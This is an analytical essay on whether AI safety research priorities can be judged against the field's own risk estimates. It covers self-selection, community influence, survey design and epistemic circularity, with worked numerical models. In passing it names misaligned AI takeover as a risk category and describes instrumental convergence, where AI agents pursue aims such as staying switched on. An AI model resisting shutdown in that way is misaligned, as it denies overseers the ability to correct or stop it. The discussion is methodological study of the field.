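# Judging AI safety research priorities without relying only on the field's own risk estimates

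## What the comparison measures and how it becomes circular

AI safety research is technical and policy work meant to prevent severe harm from artificial intelligence. It covers dangers as different as AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend, people using AI to make weapons or break into computer networks, and small groups using it to take power. Money and skilled people are limited, so funders, laboratories and individual researchers must choose how much work to put into each danger. One way to judge their choices is to compare the effort spent on each danger with experts' estimates of how large the risk is.

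An analyst first measures the research allocation, meaning how a field's papers, people or money are divided among risks. The analyst then compares it with a risk benchmark, a set of risk estimates usually obtained by surveying a panel of experts. A risk looks over-funded if its share of the effort exceeds its share of the benchmark, and neglected if its share of the effort is smaller. The idea comes from ordinary risk management. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 AI experts, points out that the ISO 31000 standard advises organisations to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm.

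### An example with two risks

Suppose a field works on only two risks: an AI system that escapes human control, and a pandemic that someone engineers with AI's help. The field devotes 80% of its papers to loss of control and 20% to pandemics. Two panels estimate the chance that each risk causes a catastrophe (more than a million deaths) by 2100. All the numbers are invented.

| | Loss of control | Engineered pandemic |
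|---|---|---|
| Share of papers | 80% | 20% |
| Safety researchers' estimate | 8% | 2% |
| Benchmark share from that estimate | 80% | 20% |
| Outside panel's estimate | 1% | 3% |
| Benchmark share from that estimate | 25% | 75% |

A risk's benchmark share is its probability divided by the sum of the probabilities, so the gap for risk *i* is aᵢ − pᵢ/Σpⱼ, where aᵢ is its share of papers and pᵢ is the panel's estimate of its probability. If the safety researchers are the panel, both gaps are zero and the field appears perfectly directed. Using the outside panel's estimates instead, loss of control's share of the same papers is 55 percentage points above its benchmark.

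The absolute size of the estimates doesn't affect this calculation. If the safety researchers had overstated both risks fourfold, the shares would still be 80 and 20, though the exaggeration would matter a great deal in deciding how much society should spend on AI safety at all. The comparison goes wrong when a panel overstates one risk *more than another*.

Proportional shares are also only a rough guide to what the next researcher should work on. They assume that the two catastrophes are equally bad, that nobody outside the field is already working on either, and that the risks are equally tractable, meaning that the same amount of additional work reduces each by the same amount. If more papers would reduce the pandemic risk but not the risk of loss of control, the next papers should be about pandemics, even if the safety researchers' risk estimates are right.

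### Measuring a real allocation

Research fields do not sort their papers by risk. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025, and counted 2,182 safety papers. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, accounts for 761 of them. Red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its failures, accounts for 422, and training models to behave as intended accounts for 398. Control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk together account for 28, or 1.3%. Silva concludes that the field publishes very little on the catastrophic risks that motivate it.

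That conclusion depends heavily on how the papers are categorized. Interpretability is a method, and a researcher may study a model's internals in order to catch deception. Moving a tenth of the interpretability papers into the catastrophic group would nearly quadruple that group. The conclusion also depends on the definition of safety. Silva deliberately used the narrow definition behind AI companies' own safety frameworks and put general reliability work in another class. Conference papers also leave out much of the field. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, describes researchers who publish mainly on web forums because conferences are too slow for them.

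In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined 684 US federal documents on AI and measured what share of those mentioning a given risk also mentioned a given sector of the economy. They compared this share with ratings from the 272-expert survey, which scored each sector's vulnerability from 1 to 5. They rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, subtracted the sector's share of documents, and interpreted a positive result as under-attention. For example, a sector rated 4 that appears in 30% of the relevant documents would score 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.45.

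On this measure, finance and healthcare get less attention than their ratings would suggest. But Hung and colleagues warn that a vulnerability rating and a share of documents aren't on a common scale. Most sectors score above 2.5 and no sector could plausibly appear in every document, so the calculation itself makes most gaps positive. They therefore use the scores to rank sectors, not to measure the size of any shortfall. Their archive also leaves out most general laws that apply to AI, so a sector under strict general regulation could look neglected when it isn't.

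### How the circle closes

These are measurement problems, and better measurement can reduce them. Circularity is a different kind of problem, which arises when the panel comes from the field being judged, because the benchmark then reflects the same beliefs that shaped the allocation.

The circularity begins with who joins the field. The study *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* opens with an imagined computer science student who reads *Superintelligence*, philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of machines smarter than people, in a campus group and decides on a career reducing risks from AI. Transformer similarly reports that many prominent, actual researchers credit Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings on existential risk (human extinction or a comparably permanent loss) with their decision to enter the field. A student who reads the same material and puts the danger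 at one in ten thousand will probably choose another career, and so won't appear in later surveys of AI safety researchers.

The people who did join the field become the experts surveyed about it. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) sought ratings of 105 areas of technical safety research and recruited mainly by inviting first authors from publications that exemplified each area. Of the 515 people they invited, 53 took part and were encouraged to rate only areas in which they had expertise. This design makes some sense because few other people can say whether a given line of work is promising, but it also means that people who may have chosen an area because they thought it important then scored its importance. The top-ranked area, predicting what abilities emerge as models grow, received a perfect 5 for importance from three raters. An earlier poll, reported in *“Existential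 risk from AI” survey results*, drew on a still narrower group. It was sent directly to the research team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, and to people who had recently left OpenAI.

O'Brien and colleagues then used the ratings to advise funders. They multiplied importance by tractability to score each area, and recommended supporting independent tests for dangerous capabilities, tools for overseeing advanced systems, and test environments for groups of AI agents. They called the results directional because the sample was small. They partly wanted to stop funders from simply following the most visible laboratories and the prevailing paradigms, but a panel of authors whose work already exemplifies an area seems poorly placed to correct for that.

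Finally, who can work in the field depends on spending. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to very powerful AI. (Coefficient Giving is also the outlet's main funder, as the article discloses.) A small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, pays for many of the programmes that train new researchers. Personal contacts also matter. Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for a research team, told the outlet that hiring someone familiar is much easier than checking a stranger. The people who get these jobs can then be chosen for the next expert panel.

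The circularity is only partial. Safety has become fashionable in university computer science departments, and applications to MATS, a leading training programme, have risen about twentyfold in three years. Some of those applicants presumably want an interesting job and have no strong view about extinction.

When the same beliefs produce both the allocation and the benchmark, the gap between them will probably be small whether or not the beliefs are true, so a small gap is not evidence that the field's risk estimates are right. A large gap is more informative, since it means that the field's own members think it is working on the wrong things. The estimates may still be correct even when the comparison is circular. Members of the field may report higher risks than outsiders do because worried people joined (a selection effect) or because members have met evidence that outsiders have not (a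 learning effect).

### Selection, shared framings and community influence

The problem has three parts, and they call for different checks.

Selection effects come from who enters a group, who stays, and who answers the questionnaire. The obvious check is to survey people who took another route. Asking respondents how well they know the arguments also helps separate selection from learning. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) did this with several kinds of AI experts. The two can't be fully separated, because people who already worry about a risk have more reason to read about it.

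Shared framings are common habits about which harms count and how to describe them. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares the vocabulary of AI safety papers with that of AI ethics papers, which mostly deal with harms to people from systems already in use. Words for catastrophic risk appear only in the safety papers, while algorithmic management of workers and unequal environmental impacts appear mostly in the ethics papers. Silva found that 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Even an honest panel can't rate a risk that its questionnaire leaves out, and adding new respondents doesn't fix this unless the list of risks also changes.

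Community influence is the change in people's beliefs after they join a community. Colleagues, funders and friends read the same documents and talk to each other, so their estimates may move together for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Their errors would then be correlated, and a larger sample would not average them out. Transformer describes researchers, funders and company staff who share offices, homes and relationships in a few cities, and warns of groupthink. It describes conditions for influence but does not measure it. Measuring it would require surveying the same people before and after they encounter a particular set of arguments.

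### The 2026 Summit survey

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security polled people who were about to attend. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs this invitation-only meeting for leaders in work on existential risk. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports the answers of the 59 respondents who agreed to publication.

Respondents gave a median probability of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%. Nobody answered below 5%, and nine people answered 70% or more. The question combines extinction and disempowerment, which respondents did not all consider equally bad. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, and added that disempowerment need not make the future bad.

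The organisers asked the same people where resources should go, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The average rating was +0.78 for the risk that a group of humans uses AI to take over, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state. It was +0.51 for work on making the future better, beyond survival, and −0.14 for misaligned AI takeover, in which the AI system seizes control against human wishes.

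The circular reasoning here has fewer steps than in the worked example, because the respondents judged the allocation directly. The survey has no separate probability for each risk, so it can't be used to compute benchmark shares to compare with papers or money.

One commenter objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with one cluster of ideas, given them memos by some of the most central people in that cluster, polled them, and then presented the result as what leaders in AI safety think. Several widely read memos had argued for more attention to AI-enabled human takeover, which came top in the survey. The commenter guessed that the invited cluster represents perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety, and said the survey mostly amplified existing voices, though it was "in some sense useful".

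An organiser replied that a skewed guest list was fair for an event about existential risk. The organiser conceded that the agenda and some of the most popular memos had stressed AI-enabled takeover, and that some people had answered the survey after reading them. But the organisers had picked memos only at the start, soon switching to ranking them by attendees' votes, and some of their early picks had done worse than others. The organiser thought it likely that many attendees had answered before reading the memos, but did not have full data. Existing disagreements over resources, the organiser said, were part of the reason for running the survey.

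The reply is stronger on the memos than on the invitations, because votes by attendees cannot correct for how the attendees were chosen. Another commenter listed five camps that care about existential risk, among them academic machine learning and the movement to pause AI, and an attendee judged that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. According to CEA's *Summit on Existential Security 2023*, a committee of eight advisers picked some of the guests for an earlier meeting, and about 25 people suggested others from their networks who might be less well known. That method reaches more people but still relies on personal connections. The 2026 procedure may have differed. Comparing the people who answered before the memos went up with those who answered afterwards would be a simple way to test the dispute over the memos.

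Some of the results don't fit well with the idea that the field just favours its own work. Respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on misaligned takeover, the classic worry of AI safety. When 58 of them chose up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% picked technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth of 14. Advocacy, policy and governance ranked near the top.

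The average of −0.14 is small. If individual answers varied by about one point, the standard error with 59 people would be about 0.13, so the true average could easily be zero. The average also combines opposing views, since respondents who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misalignment and those who expected it later leaned towards less. And the question was ambiguous, as the critical commenter noted. A respondent who imagined a fixed budget had to mark something down to mark anything up, while one who imagined a growing budget could mark everything up. Still, a panel determined to protect its existing programmes would be unlikely to give these answers.

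They are weaker evidence against community influence, because shared belief is enough to make the comparison circular, even without self-interest. A group that has recently come to worry about human takeover will call for new priorities as readily as another group defends old ones.

### Panels from outside the circle

Surveying more of the same community may not remove the circularity. *New data suggests the leaders' priorities represent the core* addressed an earlier debate about whether effective altruism's leaders shared the priorities of its wider membership. It compared the leaders with the movement's most engaged members and found similar views. Its author then raised the circularity objection that people who do not already share the movement's concern for the long-term future may find it hard to work at one of its organisations. A further sample, of people who use the movement's online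 forum, gave similar results, but forum users have largely been selected in the same way.

A more independent benchmark needs people who reached their position in a different way. Superforecasters are generalists whom tournament organisers chose for their accuracy on earlier, mostly short-range questions. Machine-learning researchers outside safety build and study AI systems, but severe harm is not their main subject. Biosecurity and cybersecurity specialists know the practical steps needed to turn a model's advice into a completed attack. Policymakers and national security staff know what governments can and cannot do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, for example, draws on 111 officials, military officers and academic or technical experts. The general public has the least technical knowledge, but a representative sample is not selected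 by career.

Each of these groups except the public is selected in some way, and the selection doesn't necessarily raise its risk estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) raises the possibility that career choice biases machine-learning researchers towards low estimates. Someone who came to believe that building AI might end in catastrophe would have a reason to stop building it.

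## How far self-selection and shared views can distort the estimates

Career choice can push a panel's estimates up or down. How much that matters depends on whether a funder is deciding how much money AI safety should receive in total, how to divide it among risks, or which research methods to pay for.

The total effort that should go into safety research depends on how large the risks are, and its division among those risks depends on their relative sizes. The choice of methods depends mostly on tractability. Two people who both put the risk from misaligned AI at 10% can still disagree completely about whether interpretability will reduce it.

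### When exaggeration changes the ranking

Distortions are easiest to compare in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. An event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. Adding a fixed amount to the log-odds multiplies the odds by the same factor whether the starting probability is 1% or 60%.

Suppose an outside panel puts the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI at 2% and from AI-enabled bioweapons at 4%, and suppose those figures are right. A panel that inflates both odds fivefold will answer 9.3% and 17.2%. Bioweapons remain the larger risk, and misalignment's benchmark share rises only from 33% to 35%. (The shares move further when the probabilities are large. The same inflation turns 20% and 40% into 56% and 77%, which raises the smaller risk's share from 33% to 42%.)

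Suppose instead that the panel inflates the odds of misalignment fivefold but those of bioweapons only 1.5 times. It then estimates 9.3% for misalignment and 5.9% for bioweapons, which reverses their ranking and gives misalignment a benchmark share of 61%. The ranking reverses whenever the ratio of the two inflation factors (here 3.3) exceeds the ratio of the true odds (here about 2). A panel can therefore easily misrank risks of similar size, but it would misrank risks that differ tenfold only if it inflated the odds of the smaller one far more than those of the larger.

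One survey gives a little evidence of how lopsided the bias might be. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett asked AI safety and governance researchers which kinds of AI catastrophe were most likely, and the blog post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes the results. People in government and policy worried slightly more about war and misuse, and technical people slightly more about failures to give AI systems the right objectives. The post puts the difference at roughly 10% against 15%, judging from graphs that are hard to read. That is a factor of about 1.6 in odds, which is too small to reverse the ranking in the example. But comparing two groups within the field can't detect a bias they share.

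### A model of who joins

A simple model shows how large a selection effect could be. Let x be a person's log-odds for some catastrophe, and suppose x is normally distributed with median μ and variance σ² among people who might enter the field. Suppose also that a person's chance of joining is proportional to exp(kx), where k measures how strongly opinion affects the choice. If k = 0, opinion has no effect. If k = 1, the chance of joining is proportional to the odds, so someone who puts the risk at 10% is 11 times as likely to join as someone who puts it at 1%.

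The distribution among joiners is proportional to the population's density times the chance of joining. The exponent of this product is −(x − μ)²/2σ² + kx, and completing the square gives −(x − μ − kσ²)²/2σ² plus a constant. The joiners' log-odds are therefore also normal, with the same variance but a median kσ² higher.

In a population with a median of 2% and σ = 1.5, about two-thirds of people give answers between 0.5% and 8%. With k = 1, the log-odds shift by 2.25, from −3.89 to −1.64, so the joiners' median is 16% even though nobody has learned anything or changed their mind.

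The real gap is of similar size. The median was 5% among the machine-learning authors surveyed in 2023 and 25% among the Summit respondents, a difference of 1.85 in log-odds. With σ = 1.5, selection alone would produce this gap if k were about 0.82. Someone who put the risk at 25% would then be 4.5 times as likely to join as someone who put it at 5%. That seems plausible for a career meant to reduce the risk, but it is a guess, since estimating k would require data on people who considered the career and turned it down. Some of the gap may instead come from differences between the surveys. The Summit question covered outcomes before 2100, while the 2023 question had no deadline, and AI advanced a great deal between the two.

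The spread of opinion matters even more than k, because it enters the formula squared. The machine-learning authors' mean estimate was 16.2%, far above their median. A normal distribution of log-odds with that median and mean has σ of about 2.4, so a k of only 0.3 would be enough to match the medians. But the model also implies that people who join the field disagree as much as the population they come from, and the Summit respondents disagreed less. The middle half of their answers corresponds to σ of only about 1.35. A minimum level of worry for joining, a narrow guest list or years of discussion with the same colleagues could each have reduced the disagreement.

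Selection on one worry also distorts estimates of different risks by different amounts. Suppose people join only because they worry about misalignment, and let r be the correlation between their log-odds for misalignment and for bioweapons. Log-odds for misalignment rise by kσ² as before, but those for bioweapons rise by only rkσ² if opinions on the two risks are equally spread. With k = 1, σ = 1.5 and r = 0.5, the outside panel's estimate rises from 2% to 16% for misalignment and from 4% to 11% for bioweapons. In this example, the ranking reverses for any r below about 0.68. Selection on a general worry about AI, which raises all the estimates together, would distort the division between risks much less.

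### How learning could produce the same gap

Evidence can shift log-odds by the same amount as selection. Under Bayes' rule, a person who sees new evidence adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio to their log-odds. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the danger is real than if it isn't. If everyone who entered the field saw evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6.3, their log-odds would rise by 1.85 and their spread would stay the same. Selection produces exactly the same distribution, so we can't distinguish the two using a single survey of the field's members, however many people answer.

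Even if selection explained the whole gap, the people who joined the field wouldn't necessarily be wrong. How much an analyst should subtract depends on why people disagreed in the first place. If their estimates vary only by random error around the right answer, those who join are the ones whose errors were high, and the analyst should subtract the full kσ². But some people may notice dangers earlier than others. If the risk is real, these people would join first and be more accurate than the population they came from.

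Several observations could separate the explanations:

| Observation | Selection | Learning | Community influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates before entry | Already higher than those of peers who choose other careers | Similar to those of peers | Similar to those of peers |
| Estimates before and after meeting the arguments | Little change | Rise, and more after strong arguments than weak ones | Rise when colleagues endorse the arguments, even if they are weak |
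| Estimates of people who leave | Lower at entry than those of people who stay | Stay high if the person left for unrelated reasons | Drift towards those of new colleagues |

Training programmes could collect such data by asking all applicants, including those they reject, for an estimate when they apply and again two years later. Applicants who were narrowly accepted and those who were narrowly rejected should start with similar views. If their estimates later diverged, the cause would be the programme or the career it led to. Separating learning from influence would still require varying the quality of the arguments people hear.

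### What the surveys of safety researchers found

Surveys within the field give different risk estimates depending on which members reply and what the questionnaire asks. According to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, Müller and Bostrom surveyed 550 people with some claim to AI expertise between 2012 and 2014. Those in philosophical or speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 20%, compared with about 7% among ordinary technical researchers.

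In 2021 two surveys of people who worked on AI risk gave quite different results. Rob Bensinger, a MIRI employee, sent two questions to about 117 people and received 44 answers. Respondents gave a median probability of 30% that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. Carlier and colleagues had sent their survey to 135 researchers the previous August, and 75 answered. The median estimate for an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%, although this question also covered deliberate misuse and so should have drawn higher answers.

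In odds, the two medians differ by a factor of almost four, and the machine-learning authors and the Summit respondents differ by a factor of about six. Changing the questionnaire and the mailing list within one field can therefore change the estimate nearly as much as changing fields.

MIRI staff account for only part of the difference. Their median in Bensinger's survey was 70%, and they made up five of the 27 people who named an employer, compared with one of 43 in the other survey. But the median was still 26% among respondents who named a different employer. The answer format may also have mattered. Bensinger asked for a number, whereas Carlier and colleagues offered a list with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could have made low answers seem more normal.

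Both surveys also give some reason to doubt that safety researchers steadily make one another more alarmed. Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a closely related risk, but only 11 of the 19 relevant respondents did. Since their first year in the field, 69% of respondents to the other survey had lowered their estimate for the classic scenario, in which a single AI system rapidly becomes powerful enough to take over the world. Some of them may have raised their estimates for other kinds of AI catastrophe, so their total estimates may not have fallen.

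### Familiarity with the arguments

A more direct test of learning is whether people who know the arguments worry more. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning, then how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. One of the safety ideas was "instrumental convergence", the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Only 21% said they knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it.

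People who knew the term better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The link looks stronger in a different comparison, where 15% of people familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of everyone else.

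Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Selection would explain the results just as well. The safety researchers in the sample were both familiar with the terms and worried about the risks, and most of them came from one Cambridge fellowship, which also funded the survey. Apparently only seven of them answered those questions, since each of their average scores is a whole number of sevenths. If the seven scored two points higher than everyone else on the five-step familiarity scale, the difference between the two groups would by itself contribute about −0.17 to the correlation.

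Knowing a research community's vocabulary is also a sign of contact with its members, so the test can't easily distinguish the effect of learning from their influence. And Field found that the more concerned participants were slightly less familiar with machine-learning concepts, so a sceptic could use the same reasoning to argue that worry comes from not knowing how AI systems work.

Field's experiment avoids some of these problems because it randomly assigned each participant one of four passages to read. Three were warnings by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a WIRED article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the change was too small to establish an effect, and the passages produced similar reactions. With 87 people completing this stage, or about 22 per passage, the experiment could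 easily have missed a moderate effect. The results suggest that a few minutes' reading won't make a sceptical expert worried, but they can't show what years of study would do.

In the same survey, safety researchers averaged 3.57 on a five-point scale for the statement that existing machine-learning approaches can produce AI better than the best human scientists at scientific research, and academics averaged 2.40. Someone who believes this statement has more reason to fund experiments on today's models. Seven safety researchers are too few to establish the difference, but the example shows how a panel could distort the choice of methods even if its risk estimates were right.

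### Before and after a talk at Harvard

A public event in March 2026 had a clearer effect on its audience. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, spent about 13 minutes presenting the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then raised counterarguments in a 35-minute conversation, and the audience asked questions. Soares and Kestin report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that 89 of the about 180 people present answered the same questions before and after.

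Their mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The question told them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The change depended on how much they had already heard:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
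| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The overall change is about 0.26 in log-odds, a seventh of the gap between the machine-learning authors and the Summit respondents. People who had heard only a little moved 12 points from a starting level near 50%, which is about 0.5 in log-odds, or roughly a quarter of the gap. An hour's exposure can therefore produce a noticeable part of the difference. Repeated exposure probably wouldn't keep adding at that rate, because people who already knew a great deal moved much less. The fall among self-described experts comes from two people.

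Studying the arguments could still raise people's estimates substantially, even though the well-read attendees arrived no more worried than the others. Everyone there had chosen to attend an event about a book with that title, so those who knew little about the subject were probably unusually worried for newcomers. This could hide a real link between knowledge and worry in the wider population.

It's also unclear from the event whether the audience learned something or merely found the speaker persuasive. Attendees' confidence rose as well, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale among newcomers, and Soares and Kestin read this as a sign of genuine updating. But a persuasive speaker can also make people more confident of a false claim. Some attendees may have felt pressure to agree just after the talk, although the poll was anonymous. The result would be much easier to interpret if a second audience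 had heard an equally skilled case for low risk, and if there had been a follow-up several months later.

### Why more respondents may add little

A large panel helps only if its members make different mistakes. If the errors of any two members have correlation ρ, then n members carry as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent people. The formula comes from the variance of an average, which is s²/n when the errors are independent with variance s², and (s²/n)(1 + (n − 1)ρ) when they are correlated.

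If the correlation between respondents' errors is ρ = 0.3, the 59 Summit respondents provide about as much information as three independent respondents. Doubling the panel would raise that number by less than 0.1, because it cannot exceed 1/ρ, or 3.3. Adding ten people from a different background would raise it by 2.7 if their errors were uncorrelated with the Summit group's, even if they were just as correlated with one another.

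The value 0.3 is only an illustration, because measuring ρ would require knowing the panel's errors, and nobody knows the true probability. If ρ were 0.05, the 59 respondents would be as informative as about 15 independent ones.

Disagreement within the panel can't be used to estimate ρ either, because a shared error moves everyone's answer in the same direction. If the Summit respondents' errors were independent, the usual 95% range around their 25% median would run from about 19% to 32%. With ρ = 0.3, it would run from about 5% to 67%, which includes the machine-learning authors' median.

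Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, reaches a similar conclusion for a novice who must choose between rival experts. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Even if the guru is usually right, a thousand followers add no evidence to the guru's own opinion. He then uses Bayes' rule to extend the point to people who think for themselves some of the time. When a second expert agrees with the first about a claim, the agreement is extra evidence only if the second expert is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. If the chance of agreement is 40% in both cases, the second opinion adds nothing.

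Goldman thinks a second expert's agreement still adds evidence if that expert has examined the first one's reasons, looked for objections the first had missed and found that they fail. He thinks outsiders can often expect this from scientists who criticise each other's work. AI safety researchers often argue with each other, and their estimates in the survey by Carlier and colleagues ranged from 0.1% to 100%, so they are hardly just repeating one person's view. But they could still share an assumption that affects all their estimates, such as how quickly AI will improve or whether advanced systems will pursue goals of their own.

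### Career and status incentives

Money and reputation can give a whole panel the same bias. A safety researcher's job depends on other people taking the risk seriously, and many of the field's donors already do. A researcher who concluded that the risk was tiny would weaken the case for their own funding. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. He worries more about a bias that affects an entire discipline, because a novice who asks for a second opinion will get the same bias. One of his examples is a research community that habitually overstates its evidence to attract funding.

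Other incentives push estimates down. Employees of AI companies may own shares that would lose value if governments became alarmed, and jobs building AI usually pay better than jobs addressing its risks. A researcher who gives a high figure can also look like a crank to colleagues. One respondent to the Carlier survey answered 65% but later recalled feeling odd about it, because respected peers would probably say 10%.

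These incentives can affect what people believe or only what they report. Asking the same people for a signed estimate and an anonymous one would measure the effect on reporting. It would not reveal motivated beliefs, because people who have convinced themselves of a convenient view will give it both times.

When funders divide money among risks, the worrying incentives are those to promote one risk over another. A researcher with a misalignment grant gains when funders rank misalignment above bioweapons, whereas exaggerating AI risk in general helps both fields.

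### Whether a field can vouch for itself

Philosophers have long argued about whether a source of beliefs can support its own reliability. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, takes sense perception as his main example. The simplest way to show that perception is reliable is to collect many perceptual beliefs and check how often they were true, but checking them requires using perception again. Alston calls this epistemic circularity, because the premises come from the source being tested. It differs from ordinary circular reasoning, in which the conclusion is one of the premises.

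He concludes that the circular argument can justify its conclusion if perception is in fact reliable and people can be justified in trusting it without first proving that it is. But the argument cannot rationally persuade someone who really doubts perception, because that person will reject the premises too. By the same reasoning, safety researchers may be justified in trusting their own estimates, but those estimates are of little use to a funder who doubts the field's judgment.

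Critics think Alston concedes too much. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* recounts an example by Jonathan Vogel. Roxanne trusts her car's fuel gauge without knowing whether it is reliable. Each time it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and notes that the gauge and the tank agree. After many such readings, she decides that the gauge is accurate, though she has never checked the tank. An analyst who uses safety researchers' estimates to confirm that safety researchers work on the right problems reasons in much the same way. Alston himself admitted that a crystal-ball gazer could construct an equally circular defence, and *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* argues that his position has more serious drawbacks than even he thought.

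His defence also applies best to sources that people cannot check in any other way. He calls a source "basic" if every good argument for its reliability must use premises from that source, and suggests that perception and memory are probably basic. Safety researchers' judgment is not basic, because outsiders can examine their arguments, run experiments on AI systems and compare their past forecasts with what happened. Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence available to a novice. For example, only specialists can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone in the right place on the day can see whether they were right.

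A funder can reasonably ask for panels with different weaknesses, but not for one that can be shown to be reliable without any assumptions. If every source needed independent proof of its reliability before anyone could use it, that proof would have to come from another source, which would need its own proof. Alston argues that such a chain must either continue forever or return to its starting point, so no belief can pass the test.

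In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 67% of the philosophers who responded accepted or leaned towards atheism, while 69.5% of the specialists in philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards theism. The essay *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* argues that the specialists are the relevant experts because they have studied the arguments for God's existence in the greatest depth. An obvious objection is that believers are more likely to choose the subject.

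At most 33% of all philosophers lean towards theism, so selection could fully explain the difference only if theists were at least 4.6 times as likely as other philosophers to specialise in religion. Explaining the gap between the Summit respondents and the machine-learning authors would take a preference of about the same strength. The essay names two philosophers, Antony Flew and Edward Feser, who came to theism through studying the arguments. Their cases show that study can change philosophers' views, but measuring how much it matters would also require counting those who moved the other way.

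The essay's main reply is that the wider profession is self-selected too. If undergraduates find philosophy hostile to religion, believers will tend to leave before they become professional philosophers. Similarly, machine-learning researchers may have chosen their careers partly because they weren't worried about AI. If σ is 1.5 in the common population, and k is 0.5 for safety researchers and −0.32 for machine-learning researchers, selection would produce medians of 25% and 5% respectively from a population with a median of about 10%.

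The reply is sound, but it doesn't make all panels equally suspect. Someone can become a seismologist without first deciding how likely a major earthquake is in a particular city. Selection distorts a benchmark most when people join a group because of the opinion the survey measures, as happens in AI safety.

Superforecasters are also a selected group, but they are selected mainly for past accuracy, which is at least related to being right. That relation may be weak for AI catastrophe, because short-range questions often reward people who expect little change, and that habit would fail badly on an unprecedented event. Career choice can also lower the group's average estimate, because a talented forecaster who came to think an AI catastrophe likely might leave to work on preventing it.

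## Using superforecasters as the benchmark

A funder who distrusts the field's own risk estimates could ask superforecasters instead. The best evidence on how their answers would differ comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022.

### The 2022 tournament

According to Williams, who wrote one of the institute's posts about the tournament, 89 of the 169 participants were superforecasters and 80 were experts. The superforecasters had previously forecast mostly geopolitical and economic questions. To find experts, the organisers contacted existential-risk organisations, university departments and AI laboratories, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. One advertisement, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, appeared on the effective altruism movement's online forum and asked applicants for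 their views on existential risk. Hundreds of people applied, and the organisers offered places to those with the most relevant publications and work history. Of the 80 experts, 32 specialised in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons and 9 in climate, while 15 studied long-run risks in general.

Participants made individual forecasts, revised them in teams and wrote up the best arguments for high and low answers. The process had four stages, and experts and superforecasters began debating each other only after months of work.

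It's hard to reward accuracy in forecasts about 2100 because no one will know the outcomes for decades. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find. The organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring for questions about years after 2030. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the most accurate predictions of other people's answers scored highest. The organisers also gave prizes for good written arguments. Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to think carefully, but it can't detect shared errors, because someone who correctly predicts a mistake that everyone makes will get a perfect score.

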